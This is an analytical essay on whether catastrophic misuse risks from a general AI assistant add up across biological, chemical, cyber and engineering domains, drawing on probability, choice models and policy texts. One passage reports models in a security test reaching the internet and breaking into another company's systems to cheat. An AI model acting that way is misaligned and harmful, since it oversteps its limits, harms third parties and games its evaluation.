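# Whether catastrophic misuse risk from a general AI assistant adds up across domains

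## The question and the ideas it rests on

A general AI assistant is a single publicly available model that is competent in many fields. The same model can help a student with organic chemistry, debug software, explain virology papers and check engineering calculations. A small share of its users may want such help to hurt people on a large scale. Developers and governments mostly study that danger one field at a time, and few researchers have asked how the findings combine into a total risk for the whole model.

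A company about to release a general AI assistant might hire four teams of experts, in biology, chemistry, computer security and weapons engineering. If each team carefully tests the assistant only in its own field and reports that it makes a catastrophic attack there somewhat more likely, the company still has to tell its board how much risk the assistant creates in all. The total could equal the sum of the four increases, fall far short of it, or exceed it.

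Adding the risks makes sense if the four dangers are independent, as fire and burglary are for a homeowner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the competition to build human-level AI, reasons this way about a broader list of dangers, including AI systems that escape control and the misuse of systems that obey their users. If several such dangers are independent, a catastrophe of some kind is more likely than it would be with only one of them. But the same paper allows that dangers may be anti-correlated, meaning that learning one is unrealistic makes another more probable. The four teams never checked whether the dangers are independent.

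Counting attackers instead of domains suggests a much smaller total. Suppose one man wants to kill as many strangers as he can and has no technical skill. The biology team counts him because the model might help him produce a pathogen, and the chemistry and engineering teams count him too. But he is one man, and he will probably attempt one attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a real case on a larger scale. The researcher Michael Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the cult had programs for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. Specialists in each of those weapons could have listed Aum as a threat, and adding up their lists would have counted the cult several times. Aum fits this argument imperfectly, though, because it did not settle on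 one method and made repeated attempts with both chemical and biological agents.

The opposite intuition is that skills and attacks combine. A plot may need two kinds of expertise, so that help with only one of them gets the plotter nowhere. In a later essay, Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, uses the word "dysergy" for scientific discoveries that are moderately worrying one by one and much worse together. A model that is known to help with everything might also attract people who would otherwise never have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a simple measure for growth of this kind:

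volume uplift = (attempts × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts × actors, without AI)

Under the formula, any growth in the number of attackers multiplies the growth in what each one attempts. The formula covers only cyberattacks, so it cannot show that help in one field raises the danger in another. But it does show that the smaller total rests on the assumption that the number of attackers stays the same.

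That premise may fail more radically. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates AI's effect on cyberattacks by scaling up the existing number of attacks, warns that this number may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. An incident in July 2026 makes this more plausible. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal security test found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat. Nobody had asked them to, so this was not misuse. But software that can do most of an intrusion unaided could let one malicious person launch many attacks.

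### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn.

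Bostrom's main illustration is the "easy nukes" thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. Glass and batteries are too common to confiscate. Bostrom argues that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would eventually have destroyed many cities.

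Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world's present condition, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives vary so widely that some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it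 unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Members of the residual can do harm only if the technology empowers them, and the number of such people needed to cause a disaster depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make a weapon. If each group can make one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive, but if a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, civilisation probably ends within a few years because only one group has to succeed. Since nobody knows in advance how many people would have to misuse a black ball to cause a disaster, Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

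### One ball or several

All of these scenarios concern one technology with one destructive use. In "easy nukes", the glass, the metal and the battery make a bomb, and all that matters about a person is whether he would set one off. A general assistant is mostly a white or light grey ball, but it might bring several darker ones within reach at once. When discussing which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, Bostrom imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling on one drags others along. That image fits a general assistant better than the plain urn does.

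One could still treat the assistant as a single ball. Everyone with access to it is then empowered, and the relevant number is how many of them would use it for mass destruction by any method. On this view, a second or third method matters only if it brings in new people, or lets the same people succeed more often or do more damage. Alternatively, one could treat each weapon as a separate ball with its own difficulty, destructiveness and residual. In a footnote that supports the idea of separate residuals, Bostrom writes that far fewer people would use or threaten to use nuclear weapons than engage in malicious hacking, although some of the motives are alike. The people willing to use one weapon may all be willing to use another, or the two groups may barely overlap.

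The wording of the hypothesis fits either reading, since it refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than a single device. Several grey balls, none of them ruinous alone, might therefore together amount to a black one. Nielsen's restatement is more useful here than the original. Nielsen would ask how vulnerable the world is, on a spectrum that shifts as technology and institutions change, rather than whether it is vulnerable. A second black ball changes nothing if vulnerability is all or nothing, but if it comes in degrees, one can ask how far each domain moves the world along the spectrum and whether the movements add up.

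The choice also affects how much a remedy helps. In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping the "tech tree" to show in advance where dangerous technologies lie, and shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. The map would address these technologies one at a time. Deradicalising a person who would have used any available weapon lowers the risk in every domain, while deradicalising someone with a single fixed method lowers it in only one.

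### Domains and uplift

A domain here is a field in which help from an AI assistant could lead to mass harm. There are four: biological, chemical, cyber, and engineering, which includes explosives, drones, missiles and other conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons serve mainly as a comparison. CSIS ranks them as by far the hardest for AI to help people acquire, because no chatbot can supply enriched uranium or a specialised plant. Work in the life sciences also depends on materials and laboratories, while attackers can carry out a whole cyber operation online.

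The borders between domains are partly a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, covers cyberattacks in one chapter and biological and chemical risks together in another. Where the borders fall would not matter if the risks simply added. But suppose the imaginary company splits its biology team into one team for viruses and one for bacteria. If both new teams count the same would-be attackers, the sum of the reported risks goes up, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

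Each team measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other resources available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift in much the same way, as the marginal advantage a determined user gains over using public documents, search engines and ordinary software. It finds that existing studies often lack adequate samples or control groups. Other work uses the term loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity it estimates.

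CSIS describes uplift in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, not severity. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access, and AI adds rungs to it. An added rung may get a well-equipped laboratory through the gate but leave a novice nearly as far below it as before, so a claim about uplift means little unless it specifies both the actor and the harm. A general assistant adds rungs to several ladders at once, but not the same number to each.

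### From intent to harm

Catastrophic misuse depends on more than uplift. Somebody must intend mass harm, acquire the capability, mount an attack and succeed, and the damage then depends on the weapon and the response. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world has been protected so far because the motive and the ability to cause mass harm rarely occur together. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a disciplined temperament, and so has much to lose and little wish to kill, while the disturbed loner who does want to kill lacks the skill. A capable assistant breaks this pattern by giving the loner the expert's ability, and Amodei expects the same in any area where great destruction now takes skill and discipline. Nielsen has a similar worry about groups with apocalyptic aims, most of which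 have not been especially competent.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that malicious people may not use what the model offers. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and could take months of patient work. Some of these deterrents are specific to biology, and someone who dislikes the thought of infection can ask a general assistant about explosives instead. Others apply across domains, since someone who cannot stick to a plan for months will fail at any slow method. Amodei considers all of this flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience and a rare motive has to arise only once. That is a fair reply about whether an attack will ever happen, but it leaves open whether help in four domains produces more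 attacks than help in one.

People who take up a difficult method because of a model may also do worse at it than those already using it. In its estimates for the most demanding kinds of computer intrusion, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that AI attracts less skilled attackers and that most of them fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than existing attackers' attempts. A rise in attempts therefore need not bring an equal rise in harm.

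States, criminal groups and lone individuals differ in their aims and means. Bostrom puts states in a separate class of vulnerability because incentives, such as the fear that a rival will strike first, could lead them to destroy civilisation without wishing to. Criminal groups mostly want money; Bostrom's example is hackers who cut off a city's vital services to extort payment. Lone attackers may want revenge, notoriety or simply many deaths. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain information and help with troubleshooting, but to remain limited by their lack of expertise and the physical work required. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much,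 but a modest improvement may matter more in the hands of specialists with advanced laboratories.

The pool of attackers is the people and groups who, in a given period, want to cause mass harm and would work at it. Most hackers fall outside it. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already taken place on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, but spies want secrets and extortionists want victims who can still pay. The company's security team may therefore be counting people who would never use a pathogen, while the biology and chemistry teams count many of the same few fanatics. If so, adding the cyber figure to the others could be roughly right even if adding the biological and chemical figures together is badly wrong.

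## What it means for risks to add up

Whether the company can add its four teams' figures depends on what the figures measure. "Risk" can mean the harm expected in an average year, the chance of at least one catastrophe, or how much the model raises either one. Addition is exact for expected harm and nearly exact for the chance of a rare catastrophe. It is unreliable for increases that each team has measured separately, which are the figures the board will receive.

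### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all of them. An attack that has a one in a thousand chance of happening this year and would kill 100,000 people contributes 100 expected deaths, as many as an attack that is certain to happen and will kill 100. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the catastrophic dangers its models might pose, calls this "expected damages". Anthropic sometimes estimates the figure roughly and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would have high expected damages.

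Expected harms always add up across domains. In any possible future, total deaths equal the deaths from biological attacks plus those from chemical, cyber and engineering attacks, so the same is true of the averages over all possible futures. This holds even if the attacks always happen together or one rules out another, as long as each death is counted only once. If someone starts an epidemic and hacks a hospital during it, for example, the extra deaths must be assigned to a single domain.

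But all the terms have to describe the same world, the one in which the model helps with everything. Suppose that any attack by the unskilled man who appears on several teams' lists would kill 1,000 people. (All numbers here are invented.) If the model helped only with biology, he would have a 1 per cent chance of carrying out a biological attack this year, which makes 10 expected deaths. If it helped only with chemistry, the same would be true of a chemical attack. With help in both, his chance of carrying out an attack is still 1 per cent and he tosses a coin to choose the method, so each domain contributes 5 expected deaths and the total is 10.

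The biology and chemistry teams each assumed that the model had made only their own kind of attack easier. Each team reports 10, and the company adds these to get 20. But the two figures can't both be true at once, because each assumes that the model didn't make the other kind of attack easier.

A team could properly estimate how much its domain adds to the total risk. The biology team, for example, would have to estimate how many people would still choose a pathogen if the same model also offered them help with explosives. Laboratory tests of the model will not measure this, because it depends on how attackers choose.

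### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Expected harm treats two identical attacks as twice as bad as one. A board may instead want to know how likely it is that any catastrophe happens at all, particularly if, as in Bostrom's pathogen example, the first one would end civilisation and leave nothing for a second to destroy. Adding probabilities then overcounts, because a year with two catastrophes enters the sum twice. The inclusion-exclusion formula removes the double count. For two events A and B:

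P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For four events, the formula subtracts the probability of each of the six pairs, adds back the probability of each of the four triples, and subtracts the probability that all four happen. The chance of at least one event is never more than the plain sum of the separate chances, a result called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Engineers use it in fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the plain sum is always a conservative estimate, and it is accurate if the events are independent and each has a probability below about 10 per cent.

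Suppose each of the four teams puts the chance of a catastrophic attack in its domain at 1 per cent a year, and that there would be no such attacks without the model. The four risks sum to 4 per cent. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a year with none is 0.99⁴, or about 96.06 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 3.94 per cent. If they are mutually exclusive, so that an attack in one domain rules out the others that year, the chance of at least one is exactly 4 per cent. The table compares these cases with two others.

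| How the attacks are related | Chance in each domain, per year | Chance of at least one, per year | Average number of attacks per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rules out the others | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| Independent | 1% | 3.94% | 4 |
| All four always happen together | 1% | 1% | 4 |
| The same few people choose among four methods | 0.25% | 1% | 1 |

Assuming independence lowers the total by 0.06 of a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of a biological attack. Overlap between rare events therefore hardly matters unless they strongly tend to happen together. Overlap alone would bring the total down to 1 per cent only if attackers used, in any given year, either all four kinds of weapon or none, which is hard to imagine outside a war.

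Overlap builds up over longer periods. At 4 per cent a year, addition gives 40 per cent for a decade, but the correct figure is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5 per cent. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* uses the same calculation for natural pandemics that kill at least a million people, of which there were four in the past hundred years. A company that assesses its models every few months can ignore the difference.

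A man who is on four lists will probably make only one attack. The four possible attacks then exclude one another, so inclusion-exclusion has no overlap to subtract, and the total risk from him is exactly the sum of the true probabilities. That total drops from 4 per cent to 1 per cent because each probability drops from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent once he has four methods to choose from. Substitution, an attacker's switch from one method to another, changes the rates themselves. Fault trees for machines seldom have to allow for this, since a relay does not become more reliable when a valve starts to stick.

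Two cases with the same chance of at least one attack can also differ greatly in harm. That chance is 1 per cent both when four attacks always happen together and when the same few people choose one of four methods, but the first case involves four times as many attacks.

The sum of risks that each team estimated in isolation will often be too high, but it can also be too low, so the board cannot treat it as a ceiling on the total risk. The union bound guarantees a ceiling only when each of the four probabilities assumes that the model helps with everything. If a plot needs both chemistry and engineering, each team may correctly find that help in its own field alone changes nothing. Their estimates then add up to zero, even though the model has made the plot possible.

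### How much risk the model adds

Some notation helps to pin down what the teams are measuring. Let S be any set of domains, and let v(S) be the total risk, from attacks of every kind, when the model gives uplift in the domains in S and in no others. The risk can be expected deaths, the expected number of attacks or the chance of at least one, provided it is the same throughout. The risk without the model is v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. If D is the set of all four domains, v(D) is the risk after the company releases the model. Then, for any domain i:

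stand-alone increase from i = v({i}) − v(∅)

joint increase = v(D) − v(∅)

The risks are additive if the joint increase equals the sum of the four stand-alone increases, subadditive if it is smaller, and superadditive if it is larger. When v is the chance of at least one attack, even independent domains are slightly subadditive. For example, if the annual chance in every domain rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the stand-alone increases add up to 3.88 percentage points, but the joint increase is 3.82. This small shortfall comes from the overlap between rare events. Only a much larger one would suggest that the domains share attackers.

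Because v covers attacks of every kind, the stand-alone increase from biology can be smaller than the rise in biological attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there would be ten mass-casualty attacks a century without the model, and that a model with uplift in biology alone would lead to eight extra biological attacks. If two of those eight attackers would otherwise have used explosives, the total rises from 10 to 16, and the stand-alone increase is 6. A biology team that reports 8 has overstated the model's effect even before anyone adds its figure to another team's. Anthropic similarly notes that how much of an attack's damage can be attributed to AI depends partly on the attacker's "alternative course of action".

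Now suppose that uplift in chemistry alone would raise the total from 10 to 14, and uplift in both fields would raise it to 17. The separate increases are 6 for biology and 4 for chemistry, which add up to 10, but the joint increase is only 7. Each domain's share of that 7 depends on the order in which they are counted. If biology comes first, it gets 6 and chemistry gets 1. If chemistry comes first, it gets 4 and biology gets 3. The shares add up to 7 in either order because each step starts from the total that the previous one reached. With four domains there are 24 orders. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, averages each domain's share over all the orders, which here gives biology 4.5 and chemistry 2.5. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company changed the model.

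To estimate how many attacks a safeguard would prevent, the company has to start from the full model and remove something. Blocking only chemistry reduces the number of attacks from 17 to 16, and blocking only biology reduces it to 14. Blocking both returns it to 10, which prevents 7 attacks, more than the 1 and 3 prevented separately. So when risks are subadditive, adding up the increases from each domain alone overstates the danger of the full model, while adding up the reductions from each safeguard alone understates what the safeguards would achieve together. A company that assessed each safeguard separately might reject them all, even though the full set would be worth adopting. If attacks require a combination of skills, adding up the reductions instead overstates the combined effect. An attack that needs help with both chemistry and engineering fails if the model withholds either,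 so the sum counts that attack twice.

The four teams cannot supply most of the numbers that this requires. Four domains make 16 possible combinations, and separate assessments cover at most five of them: the baseline without the model and the four cases in which it helps in a single domain. They don't cover the case the company is about to create, in which the model helps in all four.

The starting point, v(∅), is also a choice, because the world without this model may still contain other companies' models. Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which its systems pose beyond the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If three companies offer equally capable assistants, removing any one of them might change almost nothing, since attackers would use the other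 two, even though the three together could have raised the risk a great deal. This is the same problem as with biology and chemistry, but with companies instead of domains.

Percentage increases in different domains also can't be added together. A 50 per cent rise in biological risk and a 50 per cent rise in cyber risk make a 50 per cent rise in the two combined, not 100 per cent. And if a domain accounts for a hundredth of all expected deaths, a 50 per cent rise there increases the total by only 0.5 per cent.

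### When one domain is much deadlier than the others

The examples so far have assumed that the domains are about equally dangerous, which is unlikely to be true. Suppose instead that the model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year through biology and 100 through each of the other three domains. These figures are also invented, and they can be added because each assumes that the model helps with everything. The total is 10,300. The other three domains together add 3 per cent to the expected deaths from biology, so a modest error in the biology figure would be larger than their combined total.

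Yet the other domains may account for most of the attacks. The 10,000 expected deaths a year could come from a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. Each of the other domains could have a 10 per cent annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000.

| Measure, per year | Biology | The other three together | Share from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
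| Expected attacks that kill more than 50 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Expected attacks that kill more than a million | 0.001 | 0 | 0% |

How much a model's breadth matters therefore depends on the threshold for calling something a catastrophe. Attackers can kill more than 50 people in many ways, and the 9/11 hijackers killed almost 3,000 without a chemical or biological weapon. If the threshold is as low as 50 deaths, every additional field where the model is useful can add to the number of catastrophes, and it matters a lot whether the same people are behind the attacks in every field.

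Few events kill a million people. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used that number as the threshold for events that might lead towards an existential catastrophe. They noted that the war in Ukraine had not reached a million deaths in a year, and that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed about 800,000 people. They gave a natural pandemic a 22 per cent chance of reaching the threshold within a decade.

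Even with the threshold at a million deaths, the less deadly domains could matter indirectly. Help with explosives might divert some people who would otherwise try to start a pandemic, or help with engineering might give such people a skill they lack. If either effect changed the biological risk by a tenth, the difference would be 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than three times what the other domains contribute directly.

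California has written a low threshold into law. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An earlier version, which an analysis for the California Assembly summarises, set the number at 100 people. The model must also have done one of the following:

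- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A threshold of 50 people makes breadth important, but the list of conduct removes some of that breadth. The list omits help with conventional weapons, so the definition would exclude a bombing that killed 60 people, even if the bomber had built the bomb with a model's advice. It would also exclude damage from a cyberattack that a criminal personally directed with a model as an adviser, because the cyber clause covers only what the model does without meaningful oversight. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so ten unconnected attacks that each killed 20 people would not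 meet the threshold, despite causing 200 deaths in total. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which comes close to a legal test for uplift.

Anthropic sets a much higher bar in its own assessment. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Under its own definition, it ranks pathogens that could cause a pandemic above chemical weapons. Pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, so the expected harm from a biological attack is substantial even if very few people attempt one. A lack of knowledge and skills also stops people now, and AI could supply both, which would make the resulting harm attributable to AI. Chemical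 weapons have done great damage too, but Anthropic believes attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, giving the authorities chances to detect them along the way.

A rare event can still carry a large expected loss if it is severe enough. Anthropic quotes a projection from the International Monetary Fund that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world 28 trillion dollars in lost output between 2020 and 2025. A 1 per cent chance of a loss that size has an expected cost of 280 billion dollars. In its next risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic likewise concludes that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes this passage in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He agrees with the focus on pandemics and considers a chemical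 attack, or a biological one that does not spread by itself, a much smaller threat.

The comparison of severity is convincing, but the point about detection is less so. It holds for a single group that must attack repeatedly, because investigators can follow the trail from one attack to the next. If a model instead enabled many unconnected people to carry out one chemical attack each, catching one of them would do little to stop the rest. The deaths would still add up, even if no single attack was a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense.

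Ranking threats by how much damage each could do alone has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice.

Anthropic applies a different standard when it advises governments. Its June 2026 policy framework recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's (Anthropic, 2026). The framework prioritises biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, but leaves out chemical weapons. That omission makes sense if a catastrophe has to destabilise the world, but it is harder to justify under the recommended definition, which a chemical attack could meet by seriously injuring 51 people.

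## How attackers' choice between weapons changes the total

A small model of how attackers choose between weapons shows how much substitution could change the total and when the board could safely ignore that effect.

### A model of one choice

Suppose the pool of attackers contains 1,000 identical people. (All the numbers in this model are invented.) Each person chooses once during the period. They can attempt an attack by one of the methods the assistant has brought within their reach, or they can do something else, which for now means giving up on mass harm. Every option has a weight, a number that represents how attractive and feasible it looks. The chance that a person takes an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all their options. Economists call this rule the multinomial logit and use it to predict, for example, how commuters will divide between cars, trains and buses.

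Let w be the weight of each method once the assistant helps with it, and let w₀ be the weight of doing something else. Let D be the number of methods (a number here, not the set of domains as in the earlier notation). Without the assistant nobody in the pool can use any of these methods, so there are no attempts. If the assistant helps with a single method, people choose between that method and something else:

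share of the pool that attacks, one method = w ÷ (w₀ + w)

Each of the D teams would report this figure, so their reports add up to D times as much. But if the assistant helps with every method, each one competes with the other methods as well as with doing something else:

share of the pool that attacks, all methods = Dw ÷ (w₀ + Dw)

Dividing this by the sum of the separate figures gives

joint increase ÷ sum of stand-alone increases = (w₀ + w) ÷ (w₀ + Dw)

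A ratio of 1 would mean that the risks are additive. With more than one method, the ratio is always below 1, so the risks in this model are subadditive, though sometimes only slightly. The table gives the results for four methods when w₀ is 99.

| Weight of each method (w) | Attempts with one method | Sum of the four separate figures | Attempts with all four methods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
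| 1 | 10 | 40 | 39 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 100 | 400 | 308 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 503 | 2,010 | 802 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 910 | 3,640 | 976 | 0.27 |

When the weight is 1, only one person in a hundred takes up any single method, so offering three more draws almost nobody away from it. The board can then add the four figures with an error of only 3 per cent. When the weight is 100, any single method attracts half the pool, and the four reports add up to 2,010 attempts, even though the pool has only 1,000 people who can make one attempt each. As the weight rises further, the ratio of actual attempts to the reports' sum falls towards a quarter, because almost everyone attacks whether the assistant offers one method or four.

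So the risks nearly add while uplift is weak, and they stop adding as it grows because the company runs out of people to count. What matters is how much of the pool each method would attract by itself. If that share is p, the same formula becomes

ratio = 1 ÷ (1 + (D − 1)p)

With four methods, the sum is 3 per cent too high when p is 1 per cent, and 30 per cent too high when p is 10 per cent. Uplift can be weak in this sense even if it raises attempts by a large percentage. An assistant could increase the attempts by each method tenfold, from one person in a thousand to ten in a thousand, and the sum would still be nearly right.

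### New attacks and redirected ones

Some people who don't use the assistant's methods would attack by a method they could already manage without help, but we have so far assumed that they do no harm. To include their attacks, we can split the weight of doing something else, w₀, into a, the weight of attacks that are possible without the assistant, and b, the weight of giving up, so that w₀ = a + b.

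People who take up a new method add to the total number of attacks only if they would otherwise have given up, because the rest are replacing one attack with another. The share who would otherwise have given up is b ÷ w₀. The stand-alone increases and the joint increase are all multiplied by this share, so the ratio between them stays the same, although the increases themselves can change enormously.

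In the row of the table where each method alone attracts 100 people, help with all four methods attracts 308. If a is 9 and b is 90, about 91 of every 100 are new attackers and 9 would have attacked anyway, so the 308 people add about 280 attacks. If a is 90 and b is 9, the proportions are reversed, and the same 308 people add only about 28 attacks.

In a pool with few existing attackers, most people who want to cause mass harm cannot. Such a pool is capability-limited, and a new method creates new attacks. In an actor-limited pool, most members can already cause mass harm, so a new method mainly redirects them. Amodei's disturbed loner, who wants to kill but lacks the skill, belongs to a capability-limited pool. The 9/11 hijackers caused mass harm without AI, and people like them make a pool more actor-limited.

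A pool can be capability-limited at one threshold of harm and actor-limited at another. Many people can already kill a few strangers, but hardly any can kill a million. Assessors therefore have to specify how much harm counts as an attack before they use either label.

### When a milder method lowers the harm

Redirection matters more when the methods differ in deadliness. Suppose w₀ and w are both 1, and that doing something else is again harmless. An attack by the first method kills 100 people on average, and an attack by the second kills 10. With the first method alone, half the pool attacks, and expected harm is 50 deaths per member of the pool. With the second alone it is 5. With both, a third of the pool uses the first method, a third uses the second and a third does nothing:

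(100 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3 = 36.7

The two stand-alone increases add up to 55. But although help with the second method raises expected harm by itself, it lowers expected harm by 13.3 deaths per person once the assistant also helps with the first. This is because it draws some attackers away from a method ten times as deadly, which outweighs the harm from the new attackers it brings in.

In this model, a new method lowers expected harm whenever its harm is below the current average for the whole pool, counting people who do nothing as zero. Before the milder method was added, the average was 50 because half the pool was already attacking with the first method. In a thoroughly capability-limited pool, the average is close to zero, so almost any new method raises expected harm. For instance, if w₀ is 99 instead of 1, the first method alone gives 1 expected death per person, and adding the second raises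 this to 1.09.

Because of this effect, a company that blocked only the milder method would raise expected harm from 36.7 to 50, while blocking only the deadlier one would cut it to 5. This is a reason to start with the deadliest domain. It hardly justifies leaving help with explosives available to divert attackers, because a company that can withhold one kind of help can usually withhold the other, and blocking both reduces expected harm to zero.

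An assistant can still raise the death toll when the pool is actor-limited. Suppose everyone in the pool will attack anyway and kill 10 people each. If the assistant offers an equally attractive method that kills 1,000, half of them switch, and the average rises from 10 deaths per attack to 505. A count of attacks would miss this increase because the number of attacks stays the same.

### Specialists, eager attackers and similar weapons

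Some attackers will consider only one kind of weapon. Suppose the 1,000 people include 500 generalists, who consider all four methods, and 125 specialists in each domain, who consider only that domain's method or nothing. At a weight of 100, each team counts 625 potential users, of whom about 314 attack, so the four reports add up to 1,256. With all four methods available there are 652 attempts, and the ratio is 0.52, compared with 0.40 when all 1,000 people were generalists.

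That improvement is modest given that half the pool no longer substitutes at all, because each generalist appears in four reports and each specialist in one. Even if nine people in ten were specialists, the ratio would be only about 0.8. When uplift is strong, the board can add the figures with confidence only if generalists are rare.

A more serious problem arises in the case where adding seemed safe. The ratio of 0.97 depends on all 1,000 people being alike, each with a 1 per cent chance of taking up any single method. Suppose instead that 10 of them would use any method offered and the other 990 would never use one. Each team again reports 10 attempts, for a sum of 40. But the same 10 people are behind all four reports, so the assistant produces 10 attacks and the ratio is 0.25.

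The four teams would report the same figures in both cases, so a low rate of uptake doesn't show that the risks add. The board would also need to know whether the same few people respond to help in both biology and chemistry.

Similarity between weapons has much the same effect. Under the rule of weights, a new method draws users proportionally from every other option, including doing nothing. But someone drawn to poison may see a chemical and a toxin as nearly the same thing, so adding the second hardly increases the appeal of attacking. Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. If a city paints half its red buses blue, the rule predicts that more commuters will take the bus, because the blue buses count as a new option. Splitting biology into two domains would inflate the predicted number of attacks in the same way.

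A standard correction, the nested logit, models whether to attack and which weapon to use as separate but linked decisions. In effect, it counts several similar methods as fewer methods. If the four methods were similar enough to count as two, the ratio for the weakest uplift in the table would fall from 0.97 to about 0.5. If people regarded them as interchangeable, it would be 0.25.

These corrections all concern how people choose. The model also limits each person to one attempt and fixes the pool at 1,000. If attackers try again after failing, or if the assistant leads new people to join the pool, the total could be larger than the model predicts and perhaps larger than the sum.

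### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The US government faced the problem of attackers choosing between weapons long before general assistants existed. In 2004 a presidential directive ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. It ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them against the United States.

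The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that begins with one event and branches at each later step. Every branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence. Engineers developed the technique to study accidents in nuclear reactors. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a review published in 2008, describes how DHS adapted it. The tree had 17 stages, starting with the "frequency of initiation", the rate at which terrorists make attempts. The next two were the choice of target, from eight types, and the choice of agent. Later stages included the authorities' chances to intervene.

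Experts supplied a range of possible values for each probability, including those for the terrorists' decisions, and the computer drew from these ranges 500 times. DHS analysed each agent separately, as if the attackers had certainly chosen it. It then merged the 28 results, using the probability that attackers would select each agent.

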